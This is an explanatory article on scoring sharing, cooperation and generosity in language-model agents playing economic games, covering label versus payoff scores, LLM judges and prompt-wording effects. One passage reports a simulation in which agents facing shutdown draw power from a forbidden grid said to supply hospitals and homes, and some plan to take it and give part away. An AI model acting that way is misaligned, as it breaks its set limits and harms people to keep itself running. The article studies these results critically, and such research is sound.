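# Scoring prosocial behaviour in language-model agents: sharing, honesty, cooperation, compromise and sacrifice in games

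## Prosocial behaviour and the games that test it

Prosocial behaviour is voluntary action meant to benefit other people, such as giving money to a stranger or paying into a common fund when nobody would notice a missing contribution. Psychologists and economists study it with economic games, short exercises in which each player chooses an action and fixed rules convert everyone's choices into money or points. Since 2023, researchers have had language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same games, and have used the models' choices to score qualities such as generosity and cooperation.

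### Intention and effect

Researchers who study prosocial behaviour often leave it undefined. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, checked 273 articles on the subject from four psychology journals and found a definition in only 70. Those definitions also disagree. Under some, an act is prosocial if the actor means to benefit someone; under others, if it does benefit someone; and under a few, if society approves of it. Someone who prays in private for a sick neighbour behaves prosocially under the first definition, but probably not under the second. Neither of these two requires a selfless motive. An employee who flatters the boss to win a promotion still meets the first, because the employee means to make the boss feel good. Psychologists who distinguish altruism from prosocial behaviour keep the word for acts whose final aim is the other person's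 good.

Research on language models has adopted definitions of prosocial behaviour based on intention. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, define it as "voluntary actions intended to benefit others or promote collective welfare". But the games used throughout this field record players' choices and payoffs, not their intentions. Pfattheicher's group advises that anyone who defines prosocial behaviour by intention must also measure intention, which a single game seldom allows.

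One way to narrow the gap is to include the effect in the definition. Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024) did this for research that compares species in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*. They require an act to be voluntary and intentional and to produce a real benefit for another, so researchers don't have to guess what a failed act was meant to achieve. Li, Déniz and colleagues (2025) replied in *Prosociality is centred on intentions, not outcomes* that benefit is no easier to determine, because it depends on when it is judged and on whether the giver, the receiver or the researcher judges it. For example, food that seems beneficial when it is given may later turn out to be contaminated. They would count an attempt to help as prosocial whether or not it succeeds.

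Much of this trouble goes away in a game, because the rules specify how many points each action gives the other player. The player's intention remains unknown, and Kopp's definition also requires intention, since it excludes accidental benefits. A player who misreads the rules and picks the generous action by mistake has helped someone, but has not behaved prosocially according to either side of this dispute.

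### A language model as a player

The language-model agents in these studies are often simple. A program sends the model a prompt containing the rules, the model's role and the actions it can take. The model writes a reply, and the program extracts the action and calculates the payoffs. If the game has several rounds, the next prompt can report what happened in the previous one. An "agent" here may therefore be a model that answers a single prompt, although elsewhere in the field the word suggests a system that browses the web or runs software for hours.

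Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used this method with models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced them. They ran each game 100 times per model because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. In the one-shot games, the model was always "Player A". The other player in such a trial may exist only as a line in the prompt, in which case nobody receives what the model gives away.

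Human players are normally paid. In *Cooperative phenotype predicts climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour*, a study of people playing eight such games, each point was worth NZ$0.035, so a player dividing 100 points had NZ$3.50 at stake. A model's points usually exist only in the prompt, and whether the model loses anything by giving them up is a separate question.

### The vocabulary of games

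*Economic Games*, a guide for researchers (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021), explains the basic terms with a two-player game. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect (here, not to cooperate) without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell goes to player 1, the second to player 2.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
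| **Player 1 defects** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

The *players* are the parties who decide, an *action* is one of the choices open to them, and a *payoff* is the number that a player gets from a given combination of actions. Suppose player 2 cooperates. Player 1 then gets 5 by cooperating and 7 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Defecting pays better in both cases, which makes it a *dominant strategy*: it beats every alternative whatever the other player does. (A strategy is a complete plan for the game. Where both players move once and at the same moment, it comes to the same thing as an action.)

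Player 2 faces the same payoffs, so two players who each want as many points as possible will both defect and get 3 each. That outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A player who switched to cooperation alone would get 1 point instead of 3. If both cooperated, each would get 5, raising their total from 6 to 10. Games in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate, are called *social dilemmas*.

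The prediction that both players will defect depends on the assumption that they want only points for themselves. Game theory doesn't require this assumption, because a payoff represents whatever a player prefers, and the experimenter's points are a stand-in for it. If player 1 cares about the other player's points exactly as much as their own, mutual cooperation is worth 10 to player 1, either outcome in which only one player cooperates is worth 8, and mutual defection is worth 6, so cooperating is player 1's dominant strategy.

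This is why a game can provide evidence of concern for others. When players depart from the selfish prediction, Thielmann and colleagues allow two explanations: the players care about more than their own points, or they aren't acting on their preferences. When people play for money, researchers usually favour the first explanation. The second deserves more weight with a language model, because a model can get the rules wrong.

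### Six standard games

The dictator game is the simplest. One player, the dictator, receives a sum and decides how much of it to hand to a recipient, who has no say. Researchers use it to measure sharing, or generosity. According to the figures collected in Thielmann's guide, people give away about 30 per cent on average, and roughly a third give nothing.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. In everyday terms, the game tests fairness and, because it is a minimal form of bargaining, compromise. A responder who wanted only points would accept any offer above zero, but people almost always refuse offers below 10 per cent of the sum, and proposers offer about 40 per cent.

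In the trust game, the first player sends any part of a sum to the second. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the second player decides how much to send back. Sending represents trust, and returning represents trustworthiness. If both start with 10 points, the first sends everything and the second returns half of the resulting 30, they end with 15 and 25. If the second returns nothing, they end with 0 and 40.

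The prisoner's dilemma, shown in the table above, is the standard test of cooperation between two parties. The payoffs vary between studies, but a player always gets the most by defecting alone, less when both cooperate, less again when both defect, and the least by cooperating alone. About 47 per cent of people cooperate, but individual studies range from 5 to 97 per cent, partly because some payoffs make defection much more tempting than others. A cooperation rate is therefore hard to interpret without its payoff table.

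The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group, where cooperating means contributing to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, including those who contributed nothing. In the version that Li and Shirado used, four players share a pot that doubles, so each point contributed returns half a point to every player, including the contributor. People typically contribute around 40 per cent of what they have.

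In the common-pool resource game (Thielmann's guide lists it as the commons dilemma), players take from a shared stock instead of giving. Whatever they leave grows back at a fixed rate, and the game ends when the stock runs out. With 120 units, four players and regrowth of 50 per cent, each player can take 10 units every round indefinitely, because the remaining 80 grow back to 120. If each takes 20, the remaining 40 recover only to 60. The game tests restraint, which in this setting is a form of cooperation.

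None of the six tests honesty. For that, one player must know something the other doesn't and have a chance to misreport it.

### Why one choice rarely reveals a motive

Players can make the same choice for different reasons, so the choice alone doesn't reveal the motive. A proposer who offers half in the ultimatum game may think half is fair, or may expect the responder to refuse anything less. A player who defects in the prisoner's dilemma may be greedy, may want to come out ahead of the other player, or may expect the other to defect.

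To separate motives, Thielmann's guide recommends combining games that differ in one respect. A player who offers half when the other player has a veto, but nothing when there is no veto, was probably protecting their own money. A variant called the generosity game fixes the dictator's payoff in advance, so that giving costs nothing. Someone who gives the maximum in this game but keeps everything in the ordinary dictator game was acting out of greed rather than spite. Another variant adds an exit option to the prisoner's dilemma that pays both players a fixed amount. A player who defects in the ordinary game but takes the exit when there is one was probably afraid of being exploited.

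Unlike most human subjects, language models may have learned the research literature on the game they are playing. Li and Shirado therefore concealed part of the set-up in their repeated public goods game. They didn't tell the models that the game would repeat, or for how many rounds, and wrote only that future interactions were uncertain. They were concerned that a model might cooperate because it learned from its training text that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games. Pairing games doesn't fully solve this problem, since the literature covers the pairs as well.

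Effects are much easier to establish. In the table above, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 2 points and raises the other player's by 4, whatever the other player does, and we can calculate this without knowing what either player is thinking. Some studies skip this calculation and score an action by its name instead.

### From the laboratory to language models

Game theory dates from 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their formal analysis of strategic interaction. By the late 1950s, the psychologist Morton Deutsch was using games to study trust. The ultimatum game followed in 1982, an early form of the dictator game in 1986 and the trust game in 1995. Part of the appeal was that players had to give up real money to be generous, rather than just describe themselves as generous in a questionnaire.

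From 2023 on, researchers adapted the games to language models easily and with few changes, because the instructions were already text. By 2025 Zhou and colleagues objected that research on models relied too heavily on economic games, and on single rounds of them, and neglected behaviours such as volunteering and donating. Their alternative also has a weakness, since their first experiment went back to a questionnaire, in which agents rated their willingness to help on a seven-point scale.

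People want these scores for several reasons, which don't all call for the same result. The most practical is that people have begun to let language models make decisions for them, including how to divide money, and developers and customers want to know how such an agent treats the other side. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked representative samples in Britain and the United States, totalling 2,658 people, to judge behaviour in the dictator and ultimatum games. In the dictator game, participants judged offers from a language model acting for a person to be less appropriate than the same offers made directly by the person, although the most common response didn't change. They also thought it more acceptable to refuse a machine's offer than a human's. The study measured human norms rather than model behaviour, but its findings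 suggest that a stingy agent could lose its owner a deal.

Social scientists want to use models for a different purpose, as substitutes for human subjects. Zhou's team built 104 agents with ages, incomes and personality traits drawn from population statistics and compared their answers with those of 54 people. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reported more willingness to help than the human participants did, while agents running on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B reported less. Both differences are errors in a simulation, because the agents should be as selfish as the people they represent, so a prosociality score can be too high as well as too low.

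Someone may also want to assess a group of agents before giving it a shared task. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, into groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it contributed less and still benefited from the others' contributions. But the more copies of o1 a group contained, the less the group earned. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups averaged 740. GPT-4o also contributed less over the rounds when it was grouped with o1, which a test of GPT-4o alone would not have shown.

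## How a word becomes a score

Nobody can observe generosity directly, so to measure it, researchers have to replace the word with a procedure that produces a number. Psychologists call this operationalising the word. With games it usually takes five steps: choose a word, choose a game, name the actions, give each action a number, and average the numbers over many plays. Every step adds an assumption, but readers of the study mostly see the average.

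### The five steps

Everyday words cover more kinds of behaviour than any single test measures. Zhou and colleagues test "cooperation" by asking agents whether they would help an acquaintance with a difficult project. A model could score high on this test and low in a prisoner's dilemma without being inconsistent, because doing someone a favour is different from keeping up a mutually profitable arrangement, even though both are called cooperation.

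The choice of game narrows the word's meaning further. A researcher who measures generosity with the dictator game leaves out whether the recipient needs the money and how the giver got it, and assumes that neither matters much. Researchers then name the actions. Some use the names only in their analysis, while others put them in the prompt, where they can influence the agent's choice.

The researcher then gives each action a number. For example, if the dictator can keep everything, give a little, split evenly or give more than half, these actions might score 0, 1, 2 and 3. These are *label scores*, which the researcher assigns to the names of actions without calculating how each action affects anyone's payoff. In choosing these scores, the researcher assumes an order in which giving more than half is always better than splitting evenly.

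Averaging assumes that the steps between the numbers are equal as well. Suppose one agent alternates between keeping everything and giving more than half, while another alternates between giving a little and splitting evenly. Both average 1.5 when the four actions are scored 0, 1, 2 and 3. With scores of 0, 1, 2 and 4, the first agent would average 2 and the second 1.5. With 0, 2, 3 and 4, the first would average 2 and the second 2.5. All three sets of numbers put the actions in the same order, so the order alone isn't enough to determine which agent is more generous. A researcher who averages across several games also assumes that a 3 means the same in each of them.

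### When "give more" gives less

Working out the payoffs reveals a problem with the assumption about order. Suppose the four actions divide a pot of 100 units as follows.

| Action | Label score | Giver, recipient | Total payoff | Worse-off player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 100, 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Give a little | 1 | 80, 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Split evenly | 2 | 50, 50 | 100 | 50 |
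| Give more | 3 | 20, 80 | 100 | 20 |

All four actions tie on total payoff, because a gift only moves units from one player to the other. The even split ranks first on the payoff of the worse-off player. "Give more" and "give a little" tie on that measure, because each leaves one player with 20, though not the same player. Of the three measures, only the label score ranks "give more" first.

"Give more" does leave the recipient with the most here, but if that justifies the label score, the recipient's payoff is the real measure, and the researcher could have recorded it directly. The payoff also rises in unequal steps (20, then 30, then 30), which the label scores treat as equal.

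The defence gets weaker when the rules change a gift's value, as the trust game does by tripling it. The next table shows the same four actions when the recipient gets half a unit for each unit given, and when the recipient gets three.

| Action | Label score | Payoffs if a unit is worth 0.5 | Total | Payoffs if a unit is worth 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 100, 0 | 100 | 100, 0 | 100 |
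| Give a little | 1 | 80, 10 | 90 | 80, 60 | 140 |
| Split evenly | 2 | 50, 25 | 75 | 50, 150 | 200 |
| Give more | 3 | 20, 40 | 60 | 20, 240 | 260 |

At a value of 0.5, "give more" destroys 40 units and has the lowest total of the four options. At a value of 3, it has the highest total. The worse-off player does best under "split evenly" in the first case (25 units, although the split is no longer even) and under "give a little" in the second (60 units). The label scores are the same in both cases. They would be the same even if gifts were worth nothing to the recipient, when giving 80 units would leave the giver 80 poorer and nobody richer. Other friendly names have the same weakness. For example, an option called "compromise" may leave both sides worse off than another available deal.

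### Scoring the payoffs instead

The remedy is a *payoff-based score*, which a researcher computes from what the action does to each player. It starts from two differences:

- own-payoff change = the actor's payoff from the chosen action, minus the actor's payoff from a stated alternative;
- other-payoff change = the other player's payoff from the chosen action, minus the other player's payoff from the same alternative.

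Compared with keeping everything, "give more" lowers the giver's payoff by 80 in all three versions of the game. It raises the recipient's payoff by 40, 80 or 240, depending on what a unit is worth to the recipient. A label score of 3 doesn't show that the sacrifice is constant while the help varies sixfold.

The researcher still has two decisions to make. The first is which alternative to compare the action with. Compared with keeping everything, "give a little" in the original game leaves the giver with 20 less and the recipient with 20 more. Compared with an even split, it leaves the giver with 30 more and the recipient with 30 less, so the same action now looks like taking. The game's rules don't determine which baseline to use. Keeping everything is a natural choice for measuring how far a player departs from selfishness, and an even split is natural if we think fairness requires it.

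The researcher must also decide how to combine the changes in the two players' payoffs. Adding them gives the change in total payoff. Looking only at the worse-off player gives a different ranking, as the tables show. A more flexible method puts a weight *w* on the other player's payoff. If giving away one unit lowers the actor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by *m*, giving is worthwhile when *w* × *m* is greater than 1, which means *w* must be greater than 1/*m*. The degree of concern that a gift indicates therefore depends on *m*. A player who gives when *m* is 0.5 must value the recipient's units at more than twice their own, while at *m* = 3 a weight of just over a third is enough.

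People's choices have helped researchers decide between measures of this kind. Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, describe a 2002 experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin in which a dictator could take 600 and leave the recipient 300, or take 500 and leave 700. A dictator who chooses the second option gives up 100, and the recipient gains 400. This raises both the total and the worse-off player's payoff and narrows the gap between the players, so we can't tell from this choice alone what motivated the dictator. Across many such choices, Charness and Rabin found that concern for social welfare explained people's behaviour better than self-interest, competitiveness or a dislike of unequal payoffs did.

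The economist John Horton later presented choices of this type to OpenAI's GPT-3 models. He called the options "left" and "right", and instructed the model to care only about fairness, only about the total payoff or only about its own. The newer versions he tried mostly chose as instructed, while the instruction made no difference to the older versions' choices. His design shows that a researcher can state the measure of welfare openly without giving any option a flattering name.

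### Asking the agent

Some researchers use no payoffs and instead ask agents what they would do. In their ProSim simulation, Zhou and colleagues collected seven-point ratings for six short scenarios. "Sharing" means lending out something the agent cherishes, such as a camera, at a small risk of damage. "Volunteering" takes several hours of free time, and "recycling" means sorting the rubbish and walking to a special bin down the block. Averaged over the six scenarios, the ratings from GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B were close to the human ones, and DeepSeek-v3's were lower.

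The obvious weakness is that an agent that answers 7 to the camera question hasn't actually lent a camera. Own-payoff and other-payoff changes also can't be calculated, because the scenarios don't quantify what the agent gives up or what others gain. The team asked social psychologists to classify the scenarios by how much the agent gives up, and they put sharing and volunteering in the high group and recycling in the low one. A 6 for recycling and a 6 for volunteering therefore reflect different amounts of goodwill, but they count equally in the average.

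One personality trait in the agents' profiles, altruism (how inclined the agent is to help others without expecting a reward), was the strongest predictor of GPT-4o's ratings. The ratings therefore partly show that the model can follow its character description. That ability is useful for simulating a population, but the ratings are weak evidence of how the model would treat others if it had no such description. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless summarised the result as "human-like prosocial behavior" in a later version of the study, *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents Under Policy-Induced Inequities*.

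The second experiment does have payoffs. The agent acts as a judge with 10 dollars and watches player 1 divide 30 dollars with player 2. It can accept the division or pay a fee to wipe out player 1's earnings. Suppose player 1 keeps 20 dollars and gives 10, and the fee is 5. If the agent punishes player 1, it loses 5 dollars, player 1 loses 20, and player 2 gains nothing, so the total falls from 40 dollars to 15.

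Zhou's team interprets punishment as enforcing a norm of fairness, as economists usually do. The benefit would have to come from player 1 behaving better next time, but the agent meets two new players in every round, so nobody in the game receives it. The punishment would therefore count as harmful under a payoff-based score but prosocial under a label such as "upholds fairness". The payoffs alone don't determine which classification is right, because the supposed benefit lies outside the game.

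### Counting friendly acts

A researcher can also let agents act freely in a simulation and count how often they do something helpful. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, put four copies of the same model into a shared environment for 13 turns. Every agent loses one unit of power per turn and shuts down when it runs out. An agent can draw on a shared battery or take 10 units from a forbidden grid that, according to the prompt, supplies hospitals and homes. Agents can transfer power to each other if they meet at a discussion table, and can send messages and invitations from anywhere.

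Mohammadi and Yavari's main measure of helpfulness is the combined prosocial rate, which is the total number of transfers, messages and invitations divided by the number of turns in which the agents were active. A message therefore counts as much as a gift of power, regardless of its content, even though the paper lists threats as one use of the "talk" action.

The following figures come from the scenario with the least power. Each agent starts with 10 units and needs 12.5 to survive, and the battery holds just enough to cover the shortfall for all four. Each count is the whole group's average per run.

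| Model | Transfers | Messages and invitations | Combined prosocial rate | Uses of the forbidden grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 22.1 | 0.44 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6 | 11.0 | 0.25 | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 36.0 |

All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Llama 3.3 gave nothing in this scenario or in the two with more power, yet it scored well above GPT-4o-mini, which made the most transfers of the 11 models tested. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never took power from the hospitals, and it scored close to zero. Mohammadi and Yavari report grid use separately, but the rate they call "prosocial" leaves it out. The rate also does not count restraint in using the battery, which would keep everyone alive in this scenario.

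The paper's most striking result depends on adding a count to a rate. The paper tests a system that tells agents they feel guilty after using the grid and satisfied after a transfer, and reports that it raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's prosocial score from 0.2 to 10.94. A rate per turn can't reach 10.94 when each agent takes one action per turn. The detailed results show that this figure is the average number of messages and invitations (10.90) plus the rate of transfers (0.04). By the paper's own formula, the score rose from about 0 to 0.25. Transfers did increase, from none to 2.3 per run, but most of the reported rise comes from messages and invitations.

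Mixing the units can change which treatment scores higher. When power was plentiful, Qwen 2.5 72B made 19.4 transfers and sent 8.5 messages or invitations per run if its instructions simply described guilt and satisfaction. Under the new system, it made 1.0 transfer and sent 14.0 messages or invitations. The published formula gives 0.53 for the instructions and 0.29 for the system. Adding counts to rates, as in the headline figures, gives 8.87 and 14.02, which reverses the order.

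Counting only the transfers would be better, but it still wouldn't measure their effect. In the plentiful scenario every agent starts with 30 units, more than twice what it needs, so a gift seldom affects whether the recipient survives. An agent can also take 10 units from the hospitals and give away 5 of them. Mohammadi and Yavari found agents planning this when the instructions described guilt, and called it "transactional morality".

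### Asking another model to judge

Reading thousands of replies takes people a long time, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's output. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) uses both a judge's ratings and the players' choices, so the two can be compared.

Sun and Zhang studied Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and changed its behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers that each layer of the model produces as it processes text. They had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas, sometimes with instructions to be altruistic and sometimes with instructions to be self-interested. They recorded the activations at layer 20 and subtracted the average for the selfish answers from the average for the altruistic ones. This gave them what they call a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds roughly to altruism.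 While the model played, they added a multiple of this vector to its activations. Positive multiples push the model towards altruism, negative ones push it away, and a multiple of 0 leaves it unchanged.

The model played six games, including the dictator game, the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rated every reply from 0 to 100 for altruism. In the dictator game, ratings and gifts rose together. The model gave an average of 15 dollars out of 100 without steering, and up to 55 at a steering multiple of 3. Whether giving 55 dollars is better than giving 50 depends on how welfare is measured, as in the example of the four actions.

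In an "apology game", the model has caused the other player to lose 100 dollars and decides how much to pay in compensation. As the multiple rose from 0 to 5, the altruism rating of the model's language tripled, while its payment rose by only half. Multiples as high as 5 make the replies less coherent, and Sun and Zhang mostly restrict their analysis to 3 and below, so the exact ratio deserves some caution.

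Repeating the procedure for forgiveness produced the clearest split between ratings and choices. In trust games with a partner who had kept everything in an earlier round, stronger steering raised the forgiveness rating but lowered the amount the model sent. Because the amount sent is tripled, each dollar held back lowers the total payoff by two dollars. The steered model talked about rebuilding confidence in careful steps and offered around 30 dollars as a measured sign of trust, which the judge rated as highly forgiving. Without steering, the model was more likely to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and to dwell on what both could gain. Ratings and choices also moved in opposite directions in a game about costly punishment and in one about choosing a partner.

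An LLM judge can therefore reward an agent for sounding kind. Sun and Zhang acknowledge a further problem, which is that GPT-4.1-mini both selected the altruistic and selfish answers used to build the vector and rated the steered replies. If GPT-4.1-mini labels warm language as altruistic, the vector may partly encode warm language, and the same model will then rate that language highly. This affects the dollar amounts much less, because the judge only copies a number from the reply.

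### From a word to an action

Phelps and Russell tested the reverse translation, from words to actions, by checking whether a model chooses accordingly when its prompt describes a character as altruistic or selfish. They used three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest, but the design was careful. They wrote three descriptions for each type of character, such as "a selfless philanthropist" and "a cunning strategist", and combined them with random variations in the prompt to produce 450 simulated participants. The participants played a dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners.

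| Role in the prompt | Share of rounds in which the model cooperated | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Control (no particular attitude) | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.34 | 0.03 |

The roles rank in the order an English speaker would expect, and the dictator game sharply separates the kind roles from the unkind ones. It barely separates altruistic from cooperative, and Phelps and Russell found that difference was not statistically significant. The instructions may have blurred the roles, because they also told every participant, including the selfless philanthropist, that the object was to earn money.

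Judging by the payoffs, a model could translate a selfish character correctly into moves and still cooperate in 41 per cent of rounds. Mutual cooperation paid 5 dollars each, mutual defection paid 3, and a lone defector got 7 while the cooperator got 0. One of the scripted partners played tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the model's previous move. Against this partner, defecting in all six rounds earns 22 dollars and cooperating in all six earns 30. A purely selfish player does best by cooperating five times and defecting at the end, which earns 32. That player would cooperate in 83 per cent of rounds, more than the altruistic characters did on average.

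Nearly all the gifts in Phelps and Russell's dictator game were either nothing or 2 dollars, half the maximum, so they switched to a statistical method that treats the amounts as ordered categories without assuming how far apart they are. They then converted the results back into average amounts to compare the dictator game with the prisoner's dilemma on one scale, and concluded that the models cooperated less in the dictator game. This comparison requires a score of 0.5 to mean the same in both games, but it means an even split in the dictator game and defecting every other round in the prisoner's dilemma.

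Newer commercial models still don't reliably turn role words into the matching behaviour. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) covers five of them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs multiplied by different constants, which leaves the strategic situation unchanged. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five cooperated more under a selfish persona than under a cooperative one. At larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative persona, as expected.

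### When the name makes the choice

A researcher may influence a model deliberately, by writing "you are selfless", or accidentally, by calling an action "cooperate" or "share". Such action names carry approval, so a model may pick them without working out what the actions do, and the researcher will record a prosocial choice.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of the same model play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each other, answering only with the name of an action. When the actions were named Cooperate and Defect, three open models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B) cooperated in every round of every run. The researchers then changed the prompt one element at a time. Removing the name of the game or rescaling the payoffs made no difference. Replacing the two action names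 with neutral labels ended the constant cooperation, although the payoffs were the same as before.

They also read off which action was more probable at each layer of the models. In the smaller Llama-3-8B, this was defection for the first three-quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperation then jumped to 95 per cent near the end but fell to 39 per cent at the final layer, so the model usually defected. Llama-3-70B showed the same late jump, but the probability fell only to 82 per cent at the final layer, and the model cooperated. When asked to reason step by step before choosing, however, Llama-3-70B defected almost every time.

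Without the familiar words, the models often didn't play well in any sense, so the results with neutral labels don't show that they are selfish but rational underneath. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also gave the models 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. Qwen2.5-72B came close to a Nash equilibrium in 42 per cent of them and Llama-3-70B in none.

To test whether a name is suggestive, researchers can run the same game twice with identical payoffs, once with the loaded names and once with neutral ones. Any difference in the choices comes from the names. Neutral labels can also affect the choices, because a model may prefer "One" to "Two", or whichever option comes first. Phelps and Russell therefore used colours and numbers, swapped at random which label stood for cooperation, and varied which option the prompt listed first.

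*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a harsher version, in which the payoffs contradict the action names. If both prisoners "cooperate", each serves three years. If prisoner A "defects" while B "cooperates", A serves five years and B goes free. When B "cooperates", A's choice to "cooperate" therefore shortens A's sentence by two years and lengthens B's by three. A model that chooses by the word "cooperate" will harm its partner, and a score based on action names will record that harm as cooperation. Neutral names can't produce this conflict, so the two tests complement each other.

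Neutral names are common in recent work. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) called the actions Blue and Yellow and never named the game. How strongly names affect the newest models is uncertain. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), eight of nine models defected almost every time in a standard one-round prisoner's dilemma. The exception was GPT-4o, an older model. The constant cooperation that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos observed may be specific to earlier models.

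Models can introduce loaded words even when the prompt is neutral. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games whose choices had randomised labels such as Option J and Option F. In sample answers from the prisoner's dilemma, the models recognised the game from its payoffs and reasoned about whether to "cooperate" or "defect" before naming a letter.

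## Sharing: how much an agent gives

The usual score for sharing is the give share, the fraction of an endowment that a player hands to someone else. In the dictator game, a player who gives 30 points out of 100 has a give share of 30 per cent. Economists read it as generosity because the recipient can't refuse the gift or retaliate if it is small, so a player who wants only money has no reason to give anything.

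In 2011 the economist Christoph Engel pooled the results of published dictator games and found that people give about 28 per cent on average, though individual gifts varied widely. *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) cites Engel's breakdown, in which 36 per cent of people gave nothing, 17 per cent gave half and 5 per cent gave everything. Those who gave anything therefore gave about 44 per cent on average. A model's gifts can also vary widely around their average.

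### What the threat of refusal adds

An ultimatum offer is also a share, but it can reflect both generosity and fear of refusal. Comparing it with the same player's gift as a dictator helps to separate the two. Suppose a player gives 15 points out of 100 as a dictator and offers 40 as a proposer. The 15 points can't be a response to a veto, because the dictator's recipient has none. The other 25 are an estimate of how much the veto adds to the offer.

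*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) made this comparison for ten models. It adapted the instructions of a 2011 experiment in which villagers in north-east India played the ultimatum game for real money. The pot ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and each model made about 300 decisions per game at each size. The table averages the results over the five pot sizes.

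| Model | Gives as dictator (%) | Offers as proposer (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 3.3 | 18.8 | +15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4 | 37.4 | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.1 | 45.3 | +11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.1 | 24.9 | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | +3.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0 | 36.7 | −4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.8 | 1.5 | −5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2 | 34.7 | −11.5 |
| GPT-4 | 48.8 | 22.5 | −26.3 |
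| Kimi K1.5 | 34.6 | 5.1 | −29.5 |

The model names are taken from the paper, but two are doubtful because its list of model identifiers has GPT-5 instead of the text's GPT-5.1, and Claude Opus 4.5 instead of the text's Opus 4.1.

The subtraction works as intended for the first five models. Opus 4.1 offers nearly a fifth of the pot when the other player can refuse and almost nothing otherwise, so its offers look like a precaution against refusal. GPT-5.1 still offers three-quarters as much when the other player can't refuse as when they can.

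The other five models gave more when the recipient could not refuse the offer, which neither generosity nor caution explains. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models do not understand the difference between the games.

The prompts suggest another possibility, because they differ in more than the veto. Both include the claim that giving the minimum earns the player the most, but the ultimatum prompt contains a longer argument for it and adds that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer. A model that believes this has no reason to expect a positive offer to be refused. The subtraction is only reliable if the veto is the only difference between the prompts.

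### Offers above half

Some models offer more than fairness or caution seems to require. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models divide sums from 10 to 10,000 dollars in the ultimatum game. In some prompts the money belonged to the model, and in others the model advised a person who owned it. The other player was either a person or another AI.

On average, GPT-5 mini offered 8 per cent, Gemma 3 27B 23 per cent, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 33 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B 44 per cent. Mistral 7B offered 62 per cent and Llama 3.2 3B 68 per cent. All except GPT-5 mini ran on a laptop, so these weren't the strongest models of their time.

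Araujo and Uhlig call offers above half an "altruistic mode" and suspect that it comes from training models to be helpful and polite, but they didn't test this. In the models' own explanations, the main danger is often that the other player will refuse. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep 1 dollar and offer 9 to an AI, to maximise the chance of getting anything. Yet when Mistral played the responder, it demanded only 47 per cent on average. Some explanations also cited tit for tat, which makes no sense in a single round. The explanations may not reflect what produced the offers, but they give little support to reading a 90 per cent offer as kindness.

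To work out what the offers cost, Araujo and Uhlig calculated a forgone share:

forgone share = (highest attainable payoff − payoff obtained) ÷ highest attainable payoff.

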